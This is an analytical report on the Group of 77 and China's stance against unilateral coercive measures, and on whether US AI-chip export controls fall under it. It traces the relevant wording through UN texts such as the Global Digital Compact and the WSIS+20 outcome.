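# The Group of 77 and China's opposition to technology export controls and unilateral coercive measures

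## What the Group rejects, and whether chip export controls are part of it

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Seventy-seven states founded it in June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. The Group now has 134 members, according to UNCTAD, the UN body that grew out of that conference. They range from Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore to Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so members that share a common position can have very different interests.

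The Group has opposed "unilateral coercive measures" for decades. By this it means economic pressure, such as sanctions or embargoes, that one state or a few apply to another without authority from the UN Security Council. The term has no agreed legal definition. This matters more now than when the disputes were over blockades and asset freezes, because in October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems. Those restrictions are export controls, which are national rules that forbid the sale abroad of listed goods, software or technology, or require a licence for it. It is debatable whether the Group's objection covers them, and its own texts do not settle the question.

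### One voice, separate votes

The Group's chair rotates by region each year. Iraq held it in 2025, and Uruguay took over as coordinator and spokesperson in January 2026, as Prensa Latina's *Uruguay assumes G77+China presidency* (2026) reported. Because the chair speaks for all members in UN negotiations, they have to agree on a position beforehand. Foreign ministers set out that position each September in a long declaration, which senior officials negotiate by consensus. A member that dislikes part of the text can record its regret without blocking the declaration. The Maldives did so in September 2025, in a speech its diplomats later published as *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77* (Maldives Mission to the UN, 2026).

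Consensus in the Group does not bind its members when they vote in the General Assembly. In September 2025 the Group's ministers called on the United States to end its embargo on Cuba. The next month the Assembly made the same call by 165 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and Argentina and Paraguay, both members of the Group, voted against it. A paragraph on coercion in a Group declaration is therefore good evidence that no member was willing to block it, but weaker evidence of what a particular member would do about a particular measure.

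### A sentence with a qualifier

The legal basis for the Group's position is a 1970 General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states, which bars any state from using economic measures to coerce another into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights. In 1983 the Assembly began a series of resolutions on the use of economic measures to coerce developing countries. In resolution 78/135, of December 2023, it asked the Secretary-General to monitor such measures and study their effect on trade and development. The Group backed a successor draft in late 2025.

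The wording entered digital policy in 2003, when governments at the first phase of the World Summit on the Information Society, in Geneva, urged states to avoid and refrain from any unilateral measure "not in accordance with international law and the ..." that impedes development in the affected countries. They reaffirmed the Geneva principles at the second phase, in Tunis in 2005. In 2015 UN members put a similar sentence, about "economic, financial or trade measures", into paragraph 30 of the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. It has been agreed language ever since, which negotiators can reuse because states have already accepted it.

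Those thirteen words of qualification can be read in two ways. A US lawyer reads them as restrictive, so that states should refrain only from unilateral measures that break international law. Washington holds that its own sanctions and controls break none, so on this reading it has nothing to change. A Cuban or Chinese lawyer reads the words as descriptive, meaning that all unilateral measures are by their nature contrary to law. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, moved from the first reading to the second within a few lines of an October 2025 speech, published as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Unilateral Coercive Measures at the Third Committee* (2025). He cited the 2030 Agenda with its qualifier intact, then deplored "these illegal measures" as though the Agenda had settled the point. In fact, states were able to agree on the sentence because it left open which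 measures it covers.

The Group sometimes objects to all unilateral coercive measures and sometimes only to those that are inconsistent with international law. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), the ministers called unilateral coercive measures "illegal and illegitimate" and demanded, without qualification, an immediate end to all laws with extraterritorial impact and "all other forms of coercive economic measures". One paragraph later, they asked a UN forum to assess unilateral measures "inconsistent with the principles of international law". Iraq, speaking for the Group that December, also kept the qualifier in the Group of 77's *Statement of the Group of the 77 and China* (2025), which marked the first International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures. The General Assembly had created the day earlier that year over the opposition of about fifty states, most of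 them Western. Iraq also suggested a UN special adviser to monitor such measures.

In 2025 the ministers asked for the lifting of sanctions on Sudan, Iran, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Zimbabwe, and gave Cuba three paragraphs. They also added "the abusive and arbitrary imposition of tariffs", which clearly shows that the category of coercive measures can grow. They did not list China, the main target of the chip controls, among the victims, and neither the paragraphs on coercion nor those on digital technology mention export controls. In the digital technology paragraphs, the ministers asked for technology transfer, digital sovereignty and a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, and warned that new technologies might reinforce "structural dependencies". Critics of chip controls can use all of these phrases, but none of them commits a member to opposing the controls. The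 Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), which ministers adopted in New York on 25 September 2026, opens with the same general complaint about inequitable "trading, financial, monetary and technological systems".

A smaller set of states goes somewhat further. In October 2025 Fu spoke for 28 states, among them Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan and Venezuela. They said that unilateral measures and overcompliance, which is when companies or banks refuse dealings that sanctions do not forbid, had limited the affected countries' access to foreign investment and technologies. A year later Fu spoke again for 28 states. Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026) reported a new complaint about the growing use of tariffs as a tool of coercion. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *中方在联大三委作共同发言 敦促遏止单边强制措施* (2026), specifies that this includes extra tariffs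 that states impose on grounds of national security or human rights. It also names all 28 signatories, which are the same as in 2025. Russia and Belarus do not belong to the Group, so 26 of its 134 members signed. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa did not join in either year. According to these accounts, China did not name export controls in either speech.

### Five instruments that the term can blur

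Much of the confusion comes from treating every restriction as a "sanction". The instruments work differently, and they reach AI technology by different routes.

| Instrument | How it works | A case involving chips, software or cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | A state forbids dealings with listed people, firms or sectors, or with a whole country's economy | In 2019 GitHub, the US code-hosting service, restricted developers' accounts in Iran and Syria, citing US sanctions |
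| Embargo | A state bans most trade with one country | A US company needs a licence to sell a server to a Cuban state body |
| Secondary sanctions | A state threatens third-country firms that deal with its target | From December 2023 foreign banks risked US penalties for handling payments linked to Russia's military industry, including for some electronics |
| Overcompliance | Firms refuse lawful business out of caution | In 2018 Slack, a messaging service, closed accounts of people who had merely visited Iran, and later apologised |
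| Export control | A state requires a licence for listed items, often according to destination and end use | The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China |

The Group's complaints fit the first four rows well. Its members have lived with the Cuban embargo for six decades, and the extraterritorial reach of US law came up again at its Third South Summit in Kampala in January 2024. *UN* (Raja, 2024), a dispatch for the Third World Network, reports that leaders there objected to the "widening of the extraterritorial nature" of that embargo and called the rise in unilateral policies a major threat to multilateralism. Leaders at the Group's 2023 summit in Havana had already applied the argument to science and technology.

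Export controls are hard to include among the measures the Group rejects because almost every state with an advanced industry has them, including members of the Group. India and South Africa require licences for exports of sensitive goods. China passed a general export control law in 2020 and has since required licences for gallium, germanium and several rare earths, all of which chipmakers or other electronics firms need. A blanket condemnation of export controls would therefore apply to China as well as the United States.

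### What the United States controls, and for whom

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department required licences for exports to China of chips that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, a combination that matters for training an AI model on thousands of chips. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and support from American engineers. The department used the "foreign direct product rule" to apply the licence requirement to chips that factories outside the United States make with American technology, so it can bind a manufacturer in Taiwan. Nvidia, the leading designer, then made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and relied on computing performance, which brought those versions under the requirement. It also extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, including Group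 members Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Viet Nam and Pakistan, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

The Biden administration issued the widest version of the chip controls in its last week, in January 2025. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies in the top tier could buy almost freely. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Iran, could expect to be refused. All other countries were in a middle tier, each with a default ceiling equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, with exemptions for small orders and for companies that met US security conditions. No member of the Group was in the top tier. India, Brazil, Singapore and Kenya, which had not needed a licence for ordinary purchases of these chips, now faced a quota. Of all the chip rules, this one was the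 most likely to unite the Group, but it never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

Its replacement is closer to case-by-case dealing. The limits for China have changed several times. In April 2025 Washington required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the earlier limits, then allowed sales that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made exports of the much stronger H200 possible by replacing its presumption of denial with individual review. Exporters have to show, among other things, that sales to China do not reduce supply to American customers, and Washington collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips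 stayed above the limit.

The United States shifted its emphasis to selling AI technology to much of the rest of the Group. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote, and help finance, exports of "full-stack" American AI packages, which combine chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 top-end chips each to two state-backed companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates.

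US export controls therefore affect the Group's members differently. China needs a licence and may get one for older chips. Cuba, Iran and North Korea can expect refusal under embargoes that long predate the AI chip controls. Gulf states need licences and have obtained them for large numbers of chips. Buyers in most of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia need no licence for the chips themselves, unless their parent company is in China or another embargoed country. In most of those countries, shortages of money, electricity and engineers limit AI far more than US export controls do.

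### Are the chip controls coercive measures?

The argument that chip export controls are among the measures the Group rejects rests on four claims: the United States imposes them without UN authority, intends them to coerce, breaks international law by imposing them, and harms development. To fit the Group's wording, the controls must at least break international law and harm development, and to count as "coercive" they must be intended to coerce.

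Nobody disputes that chip export controls lack UN authority, since the Security Council has ordered no restriction on AI chips. But the UN Charter, while it empowers the Council to impose economic measures, does not reserve them to it, and states are in general free to choose their trading partners. The International Court of Justice took this view in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua, a member of the Group, had brought against the United States. The judges held that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, absent a treaty or other specific obligation, and they declined to treat the US trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. They did find that the embargo violated a bilateral treaty of friendship. Opponents of unilateral measures can therefore draw on the judgment, but they need to identify a specific commitment that was broken. Since 2004,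 the Council's resolution 1540 has even required every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction.

It is harder to show that chip controls are coercive. Under the 1970 declaration, coercion means pressing a state to change how it uses its sovereign rights. Defenders of chip controls usually argue that they withhold a capability rather than press for a change in policy. Washington's stated aim in 2022 was to deny a capability to China's military and security services, and it named no policy change that would end the restrictions. The US embargo on Cuba is plainly different, because Congress has tied it by statute to political change there.

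That defence was stronger in 2022 than it is now. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China, and in July it lifted the requirement after Beijing agreed to ease its own curbs on rare earths. US officials linked the resumption of H20 sales to the same deal. A control that a government imposes and lifts in a trade negotiation is leverage, whatever its security rationale, and a 25 per cent levy is hard to reconcile with the claim that the goods are too dangerous to sell. China used its rare-earth licences in the same way. The answer on this point therefore varies by measure. The rules of October 2022 look mainly like denial, while the software episode of 2025 looks a good deal like coercion.

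Whether the chip controls are lawful is mostly a question of trade law, and no tribunal has settled it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade forbids most export restrictions, including those imposed through licences. It also lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in circumstances that include trade supplying a military establishment and an "emergency in international relations". China began a World Trade Organization case against the controls in December 2022. The United States maintains that a state alone judges its own security needs. WTO panels have rejected that view, first in a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia and then in cases over US metal tariffs, and have examined for themselves whether an emergency existed. But a losing party can leave a case unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to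 hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks appointments to it. The Group's ministers deplored that impasse in their 2025 declaration. It affects their own formula, which depends on a finding of unlawfulness that the trading system is in no position to make.

The Group has the most evidence for its claim of harm to development, though most of that evidence concerns sanctions. In December 2025 Iraq cited a report by the Secretary-General as confirmation that unilateral measures damage trade, public health, food security and technology transfer. The chip controls also do harm, mostly to China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. For most other members the harm since May 2025 is indirect. They depend on a supplier whose government has shown that it can set a quota for them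 and withdraw it within four months. That is a serious reason to want other suppliers, but it is weak evidence that a measure "impedes the full achievement" of anyone's development, which is the standard in paragraph 30.

On balance, most international lawyers would read the Group's formula as not covering the general rules of 2022 and 2023, though China would disagree. The January 2025 quotas would have given the Group its strongest argument about harm, because they applied to so many members that Washington did not regard as adversaries. But they too were meant to deny access to chips more than to change any government's policy.

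### The test that China set

Developing countries have had a chance to vote on export restrictions separately from the disputes over Cuba and Iran. In 2021 China brought a resolution to the Assembly on "peaceful uses" of technology in the context of international security. It expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports of materials, equipment and technology to developing countries. It also urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, wording that again leaves out restrictions those obligations permit. The United States and its allies saw the resolution as an attack on the supplier groups through which they coordinate controls on sensitive goods.

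The resolution received 78 votes in favour and 53 against, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). The Group has 134 members, including China, and all but the State of Palestine could vote. Since only 78 countries supported the resolution, at least 55 of the Group's 133 voting members opposed it, abstained or did not vote.

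China returned to the subject, and in November 2024 a newer draft came before the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Many of its sponsors were not under heavy sanctions. The United Nations report on the committee's work lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Rwanda and Solomon Islands alongside Russia, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and records that Ethiopia, Djibouti and Uganda joined later. Opponents forced a separate vote on one paragraph of the preamble, and the committee kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. Algeria, Angola, Bahrain, Bangladesh and Bolivia were among those in favour. Belarus, which is outside the Group, also voted in favour, so at least 47 Group members did not back the paragraph.

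The two counts are not strictly comparable, since one is for a whole resolution in the full Assembly and the other for a single paragraph in committee. The rise from 78 to 87 may reflect some movement toward China's view. An abstention also does not amount to approval of American chip policy. Some members of the Group, including Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa, belong to at least one of the supplier groups that China was criticising. Others may have seen no gain in taking sides between Washington and Beijing. Still, nearly the whole Group votes against the embargo on Cuba, a single small country, while more than a third of it did not support a text on export restrictions that China sponsored and whose stated beneficiaries were developing countries.

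## The Global Digital Compact: the demand that was left out

Cuba chaired the Group in 2023, when UN members held their first consultations on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Members adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on development, security and UN reform. Because Cuba was under a US embargo, it had an interest in using the Compact against economic coercion.

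In September 2023 Cuba hosted a summit of the Group in Havana on science, technology and innovation. Prensa Latina, the Cuban state news agency, reported that leaders called unilateral coercive measures a serious obstacle to progress in all three. They also condemned "technological monopolies" and agreed that states which control information and communication technologies should not use them to contain and suppress the legitimate development of others.

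That last point comes closest to the chip controls, because it concerns how a state uses a technological lead, whether or not that use is called a sanction. The leaders named no state, but President Xi Jinping had used very similar words that March, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, linked the summit to the same dispute and warned that any developing country that made a technological breakthrough could become a target of US suppression.

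### What the Group asked for

The Group also submitted a position paper in 2023, *G77 and China inputs to the Global Digital Compact discussions*. Most of its 73 paragraphs are about connectivity, skills, finance and data, while four deal with restrictions that other states impose.

Paragraph 12 repeats the Havana declaration's sentence that states dominant in ICT should not use their advances as "tools for containment and suppression". The Group then asked that the Compact reject unilateral sanctions and all other economic coercion against developing countries, as well as laws that reach beyond a state's borders. It also wanted the Compact to call for an "open, stable and resilient" supply chain of ICT products and services, a phrase that closely follows a data-security initiative China launched in 2020. In paragraph 27 the Group asked states to recognise that coercive measures make it harder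 for developing countries to connect to the Internet. In paragraph 68 it proposed an international technology framework that could offer developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies and end "discriminatory restrictions".

In paragraph 28, the Group asked that the Compact guarantee "no restrictions" on developing countries' access to "ICT materials, equipment and technology". The paper does not mention export controls or chips, but a licence requirement for AI chips is plainly a restriction on access to ICT equipment, and China counts itself a developing country. This is the closest the Group came, in its proposals for the Compact, to rejecting export controls as such. The demand is also so broad that the Group's own members could not have kept to it. When China began to license gallium and germanium exports that summer, it made no exception for developing countries.

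None of these passages has the qualifier about international law that made the older UN formula acceptable. The Group was asking for more than states had agreed to in 2015.

Cuban diplomats presented the demands in two statements on 25 May 2023. In the G77 and China's *Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China* (2023), on digital trust and security, Mercedes De Armas García said at the consultations that coercive measures against developing countries undermine digital trust and international cooperation, and she repeated the point about Internet access. Adiel Guevara Rodríguez's speech on AI, the G77 and China's *Statement of the Group of 77 and China* (2023), does not mention coercive measures but repeats the request for preferential access and an end to discriminatory restrictions. So seven months after Washington's first chip rules, the Group was still talking about coercion mainly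 in connection with the Internet. Its wording on AI was vaguer and could refer to export controls, but also to high prices or patents.

Uganda took over the chair in 2024 and continued to make the demand, but with less emphasis. In the G77 and China's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) of 12 February, its deputy ambassador, Godfrey Kwoba, complained that an issues paper by the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, who co-facilitated the negotiations, had left out ideas vital to the Group, such as technology transfer. Among many priorities, he listed refraining from "any unilateral economic, financial or trade measures", again without the qualifier. He repeated the request for preferential access but dropped the words about discriminatory restrictions. The Group's statement of 29 February, also titled *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), reduced the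 demand to an abbreviation in the third of its fourteen points, which asked that the Compact's principles address obstacles to technology "including UCMs".

### Four drafts without the word

The co-facilitators did not take up the request. The word "unilateral" does not appear in the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, which they issued in April 2024. It is also absent from the first revision in May, the second revision of 26 June, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) of 11 July and the adopted Compact.

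It is less clear who kept the demand out. *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), published by the Geneva-based observatory Digital Watch, records no state objecting to the Group's request that day, but it also omits the request itself while listing several of the Group's other points. The United States did insist that any technology transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. Britain later told the General Assembly that it had defended the legality of its sanctions "throughout the negotiations", which shows that the subject came up in the talks on the Pact and its annexes, but does not show where. The co-facilitators may not have needed a formal objection to leave the demand out. The United States and EU members, including Sweden, regularly vote against the Assembly's resolutions on human rights and unilateral coercive measures, and the text needed their support because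 it had to pass by consensus.

The Group had one clear chance to insist on its demand, when the co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a delegation objects before a deadline. The *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) gives the deadline as 3 p.m. New York time on 16 July. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from DENIC, the registry for German Internet addresses, reports that more than ten delegations objected, including the EU, the United States, Russia and the Group.

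Unilateral measures do not seem to have been among the reasons. Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, lists three subjects that states reopened: Internet governance, AI governance and the follow-up to the Compact. DENIC describes Western unease about new institutions and processes for data, AI and follow-up. Surasky relied on a leaked draft and indirect reports, so he may have missed a complaint by the Group about coercion. Even if the Group did complain, it accepted a Compact without the wording two months later, although it had shown that it would block a text it disliked. Either it did not press the point or it gave way in return for something else. Surasky also reports clashes inside the Group during these weeks, which would have made it harder to hold out.

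### What survived, and what it asks of an exporter

Some of the Group's wording did reach the Compact. Paragraph 27 of the G77 and China paper described the damage done by coercive measures and called for an "open, fair, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment" for digital technology in developing countries. In paragraph 21(a) of the first revision, the co-facilitators repeated this call almost word for word, but left out the reference to coercive measures and changed "developing countries" to "all". In the second revision, they added the aim of enabling small businesses to enter the digital economy and compete in it.

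Under paragraph 21(a), states commit to "foster" an environment. Critics of chip controls can argue that a licence rule that sorts buyers by country is discriminatory on its face. An exporting state can reply that the paragraph is about market access for small firms, and it has had the stronger argument since the second revision. American companies could also invoke the word "non-discriminatory" against China's blocking of foreign online services.

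The supply-chain commitment did not appear until the third revision, where paragraph 21(e) commits states to maintaining "stable and resilient supply chains" of digital products and services. The Group had asked for chains that were "open, stable and resilient". The omission of "open" matters because the United States has for years used "resilient" to describe its own policy of subsidising domestic chip factories and relying less on China. A government can therefore restrict sales to China and still claim to be honouring 21(e). The paragraph would offer stronger grounds for objecting to sudden changes, such as a supplier halting exports overnight in a trade dispute, but it does not define how much disruption is too much.

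The Group got technology transfer into the Compact, but not on the terms it wanted. Kwoba had asked for transfer "on favorable terms" for developing countries. The Compact instead says "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The zero draft had also called such transfers "voluntary", but the co-facilitators removed the word in the first revision. The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records that, in a debate on 7 October 2024, the United States said it read the language as referring to voluntary transfers. Britain took the same position.

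The phrase "mutually agreed terms" protects companies from having to hand over technology against their will, whereas an export control stops a company that wants to sell. Nvidia and a Chinese buyer can agree on every term of a sale and still need a licence from the US Commerce Department. A promise to promote technology transfer on mutually agreed terms has no bearing on whether the department should grant that licence.

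Paragraphs 60 to 62 concern compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI systems. In them, states encourage partnerships that increase access to compute, undertake to use existing bodies to build skills and capacity in high-performance computing, and promote cooperation on "affordable compute resources" in developing countries. For many of the Group's poorer members, these commitments are more useful than a condemnation of sanctions would have been, because cost is the main obstacle. But making compute affordable does not remove export controls, which restrict who may buy chips at any price. The United States could meet all three paragraphs by paying for cloud computing in Kenya while refusing to license any chips for China.

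Successive drafts weakened the funding proposal behind these paragraphs. In the zero draft and the first revision, the co-facilitators proposed an AI fund of $100 million, partly to support compute capacity. The whole sum would have bought a little over 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $30,000 each, compared with the default ceiling of about 50,000 that the United States later set for a middle-tier country. The second revision kept the fund but gave no amount and no longer linked it to compute. The third replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options.

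Two general clauses give exporting states further grounds to defend their controls. The Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", a limit that the co-facilitators added to its statement of purpose in the third revision. The United States justifies its chip controls by citing the military uses of AI. States are also to carry out the Compact while respecting "national policies and priorities and applicable legal frameworks". Developing countries usually want such wording to protect their own freedom to regulate, but it also covers US export laws.

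### Adoption, and the sentence in the Pact

The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote on 22 September 2024. Just beforehand, Russia proposed an amendment, with support from Iran, North Korea and Syria among others. These four are among the most heavily sanctioned states in the world, and all but Russia belonged to the Group, yet they did not use this obvious opportunity to raise coercive measures. UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024) reports that the amendment concerned non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and the primacy of decisions by governments. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Most of the Group thus voted to protect a package that omitted its own demand on digital coercion.

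In the October debate, several members of the Group expressed other regrets. Egypt regretted that states had not agreed on ambitious language about flexibility in intellectual property rights, which it wanted for developing countries' digital industries. Cuba blamed "a single country" for the lack of deep reform in the international financial institutions. Fu Cong, for China, objected to a "small circle or small block" monopolising the governance of new technologies but mentioned neither sanctions nor export controls. The United States began its list of reservations by saying that neither the Pact nor its annexes altered anyone's legal rights or duties. On that view, even the Group's preferred wording would have had no legal force, though negotiators could have reused it as agreed language in later digital texts.

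The Group did get language on unilateral economic measures in the Pact itself, whose passage on the multilateral trading system repeats the 2015 compromise sentence, including its qualifier. This may help explain why the Group accepted the Compact without the sentence, although no participant has confirmed such a trade. Because the Compact is an annex to the same resolution, a lawyer for China could argue that the sentence also covers digital goods.

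Britain's delegate told the UN General Assembly in October that British sanctions "are in accordance with international law and the Charter". On this restrictive reading of the sentence in the Pact, which Washington shares, neither government has to change anything.

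## The 2025 information-society review: the demand that was accepted in general terms

The Group's next opportunity came in 2025, when the General Assembly held WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The review covered many of the Compact's subjects, including connectivity, finance, Internet governance and AI. This time governments adopted a one-sentence paragraph on unilateral measures, with the usual qualifier about international law. Negotiators rewrote it in the last days of the talks, and the Group complained afterwards that the result was diluted.

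### Seven amendments, one with the qualifier

The ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, Suela Janina and Ekitela Lokaale, co-facilitated the talks. Their zero draft had no paragraph on unilateral measures. *Zero Draft*, a marked-up copy published by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), contains the Group's proposed additions. It still has working notes such as "keep" and "seek clarification", so it shows what members were thinking of asking for rather than a finished position.

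Three of the amendments are close to what the Group had wanted in the Compact. In paragraph 7ter, meant for the introduction, the Group again told states that dominate digital technology not to use their advances for "containment and suppression". It also rejected unilateral sanctions and called for an "open, stable and resilient" supply chain. In paragraph 14bis it asked for "urgent and effective measures" to eliminate coercive economic measures against developing countries. For paragraph 35bis it took the 2030 Agenda's sentence on "economic, financial or trade measures", dropped the qualifier, and added that coercive measures hinder participation in the digital economy.

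Three others are more specific. In paragraph 106bis the Group noted "with deep concern" that coercive measures deny people access to platforms, applications and Internet services, as developers in Iran and Syria have experienced. In paragraph 49pre it asked for no restrictions on developing countries' access to "ICT materials, equipment and technology". Of the demands in the Group's 2023 paper, this one had come closest to rejecting export controls. The Group now tied it to environmental challenges, especially climate change, so a buyer could have invoked it for a weather-modelling computer but hardly for one used to train chatbots.

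For paragraph 102ter of the AI section, the Group proposed to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which is as vague as its 2023 wording on AI. The paragraph also refers to "AI Plus", the name of a Chinese government programme, which suggests that the wording came from China.

The seventh amendment, paragraph 59bis, was much more modest. The Group copied the sentence on unilateral measures, including its qualifier, almost word for word from the summit's 2003 declaration. The co-facilitators used this amendment. In the talks on the Compact, the Group had asked for an unqualified rejection of such measures and got nothing. In 2025 it asked for much the same, but it also offered a sentence that governments had accepted at the summit under review, which made it hard for any of them to call the wording new.

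In a gain that attracted less attention, the Group also got most of its proposed paragraph 34quart wording adopted, which described an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" as a requirement for digital cooperation and for bringing developing countries into global value chains. The co-facilitators left out the word "just".

The co-facilitators sided with neither the EU nor the Group on technology transfer. In its own edits, also published as UN DESA's *Zero Draft*, the EU wanted any transfer to be "voluntary" and on mutually agreed terms. The Group wanted "concessional preferential terms", although it left "mutually agreed terms" in its own paragraph on AI training and research. The adopted text includes "mutually agreed terms" but not "voluntary", as in the Compact. The co-facilitators also left out the EU's call for countries to avoid "unwanted dependencies" in their digital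 infrastructure. European governments often use such phrases with Chinese equipment in mind, but a country that relies on American chips could have quoted this one too.

### Four revisions, two wordings

The sentence on unilateral measures first appeared on 7 November, as paragraph 50 of the first revision, UN DESA's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The second revision, published on 3 December (UN DESA, 2025), kept the same wording in paragraph 51, and the third, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) of 11 December, kept it in paragraph 52. Two days later, in UN DESA's fourth revision, the co-facilitators replaced it with a different sentence. The Assembly adopted the new sentence unchanged, as paragraph 52 of resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the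 General Assembly* (2025).

| Text | Measures covered | What states should do | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 Agenda (2015) | "any unilateral economic, financial or trade measures" | Refrain from "promulgating and applying" them | To economic and social development, "particularly in developing countries" |
| First, second and third revisions (7 November to 11 December 2025) | "any unilateral measure" | Take steps to avoid them, and refrain from them | To economic and social development and to the well-being of people in the affected countries |
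| Fourth revision (13 December) and resolution 80/173 | "unilateral economic measures" | Refrain from "promulgating and applying" them | To economic and social development, "particularly in developing countries" |

All these versions apply only to measures "not in accordance with international law", so the legal dispute over that phrase is the same under each. The other differences matter, and not all of them hurt the Group.

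Changing "any unilateral measure" to "unilateral economic measures" narrows the sentence. Under the older wording, a government could also have complained about non-economic steps, such as an order to disconnect its networks or bar its engineers from a standards body. The new wording gives the United States another argument that the sentence does not cover its chip licence rules, because it describes them as security measures. That argument is fairly weak, since a rule that blocks a sale restricts trade whatever its motive.

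The co-facilitators' new sentence repeats the 2030 Agenda's but omits "any" and "financial or trade". An export control is a trade measure by any ordinary definition. "Economic" probably includes trade, but a lawyer comparing the two texts can argue that negotiators left "trade" out on purpose. The argument that the sentence doesn't cover export controls would have been even weaker if the co-facilitators had copied the Agenda's wording in full.

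The removal of the clause on well-being probably helps critics of chip controls, because under the adopted sentence a measure need only harm development. Under the first three revisions, it had to impede development and also hinder people's well-being. Cuba and Iran can try to show both with evidence about medicines and food, but it is much harder to show that a licence requirement for AI chips lowers a population's well-being. The change hurt states under heavy sanctions, because the clause dealt with their most persuasive evidence.

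The new wording is also less useful to them against overcompliance, where banks and cloud companies refuse lawful customers. Under the earlier drafts, states were to "take steps with a view to the avoidance of" unlawful measures, which could be read as a request for precautions, such as clear guidance from a finance ministry to prevent those refusals. Under the new wording, states are only to refrain from "promulgating and applying" unlawful measures.

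The co-facilitators also cut "in building the information society", the only part of the sentence about digital technology, so the remaining wording could appear in a UN text on another subject.

### Where the sentence ended up

Paragraph 52 comes directly after a paragraph on technology transfer in the section on the "enabling environment", which is mostly about laws and regulations that attract investment. The Group had wanted a heading that referred to an "international environment", which would have made other countries' export restrictions a natural subject. Although it had also proposed language on restrictions for the introduction and for the sections on the digital economy, the environment, Internet governance and AI, and had called for a mention of coercive measures in its notes on the human rights section, the Group got only one sentence, in the enabling environment section.

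The AI section, paragraphs 84 to 87, mentions neither sanctions nor export controls. In paragraph 85, states encourage partnerships that increase access to open AI models, training data and compute. The first revision had mentioned only building capacity in high-performance computing, so the addition of "compute" during the talks was a gain for developing countries. But like the Compact's paragraphs on compute, paragraph 85 does not affect export licences.

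Paragraph 30 may be more useful to opponents of chip controls than paragraph 52. It contains the passage on an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" that began as a Group amendment, and it has no qualifier about international law. The Compact links a similar commitment to small businesses, which gave exporting states an easy reply. Paragraph 30 links it to global value chains, and chips are a standard example of one, so the charge that licence rules discriminate between countries is harder to dismiss. The paragraph's weakness is that governments only "emphasize" that such an environment is required, and do not undertake to provide it.

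A country facing sudden changes in export rules could also cite paragraph 49, which says that the summit's goals benefit from a "predictable and transparent" policy environment. The second revision had said that the goals required such an environment, but the third introduced the weaker wording, which later versions kept.

### The last week

The sentence on unilateral measures was one of several changes made to the text between 11 and 13 December, many of which suited the United States. The third revision had states "reaffirm" the Compact's approach to AI and data governance and "welcome" the establishment of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The fourth had them only "note" both. The United States objected to references to the Compact and the panel when the Assembly met, so the narrower sentence on unilateral measures was probably another concession to it. But Britain and the EU had the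 same interest in that change and may have asked for it too.

The fourth revision also included a gain for developing countries. The third revision had called for an AI research fellowship and training for officials "within existing mandates and resources". The co-facilitators added research programmes to that paragraph and removed its limit on resources.

The text still nearly failed. Delegations broke a silence procedure, and the United States threatened to withhold its support. Annalena Baerbock, the German president of the General Assembly, then proposed a compromise that allowed the Assembly to adopt the text without a vote on 17 December.

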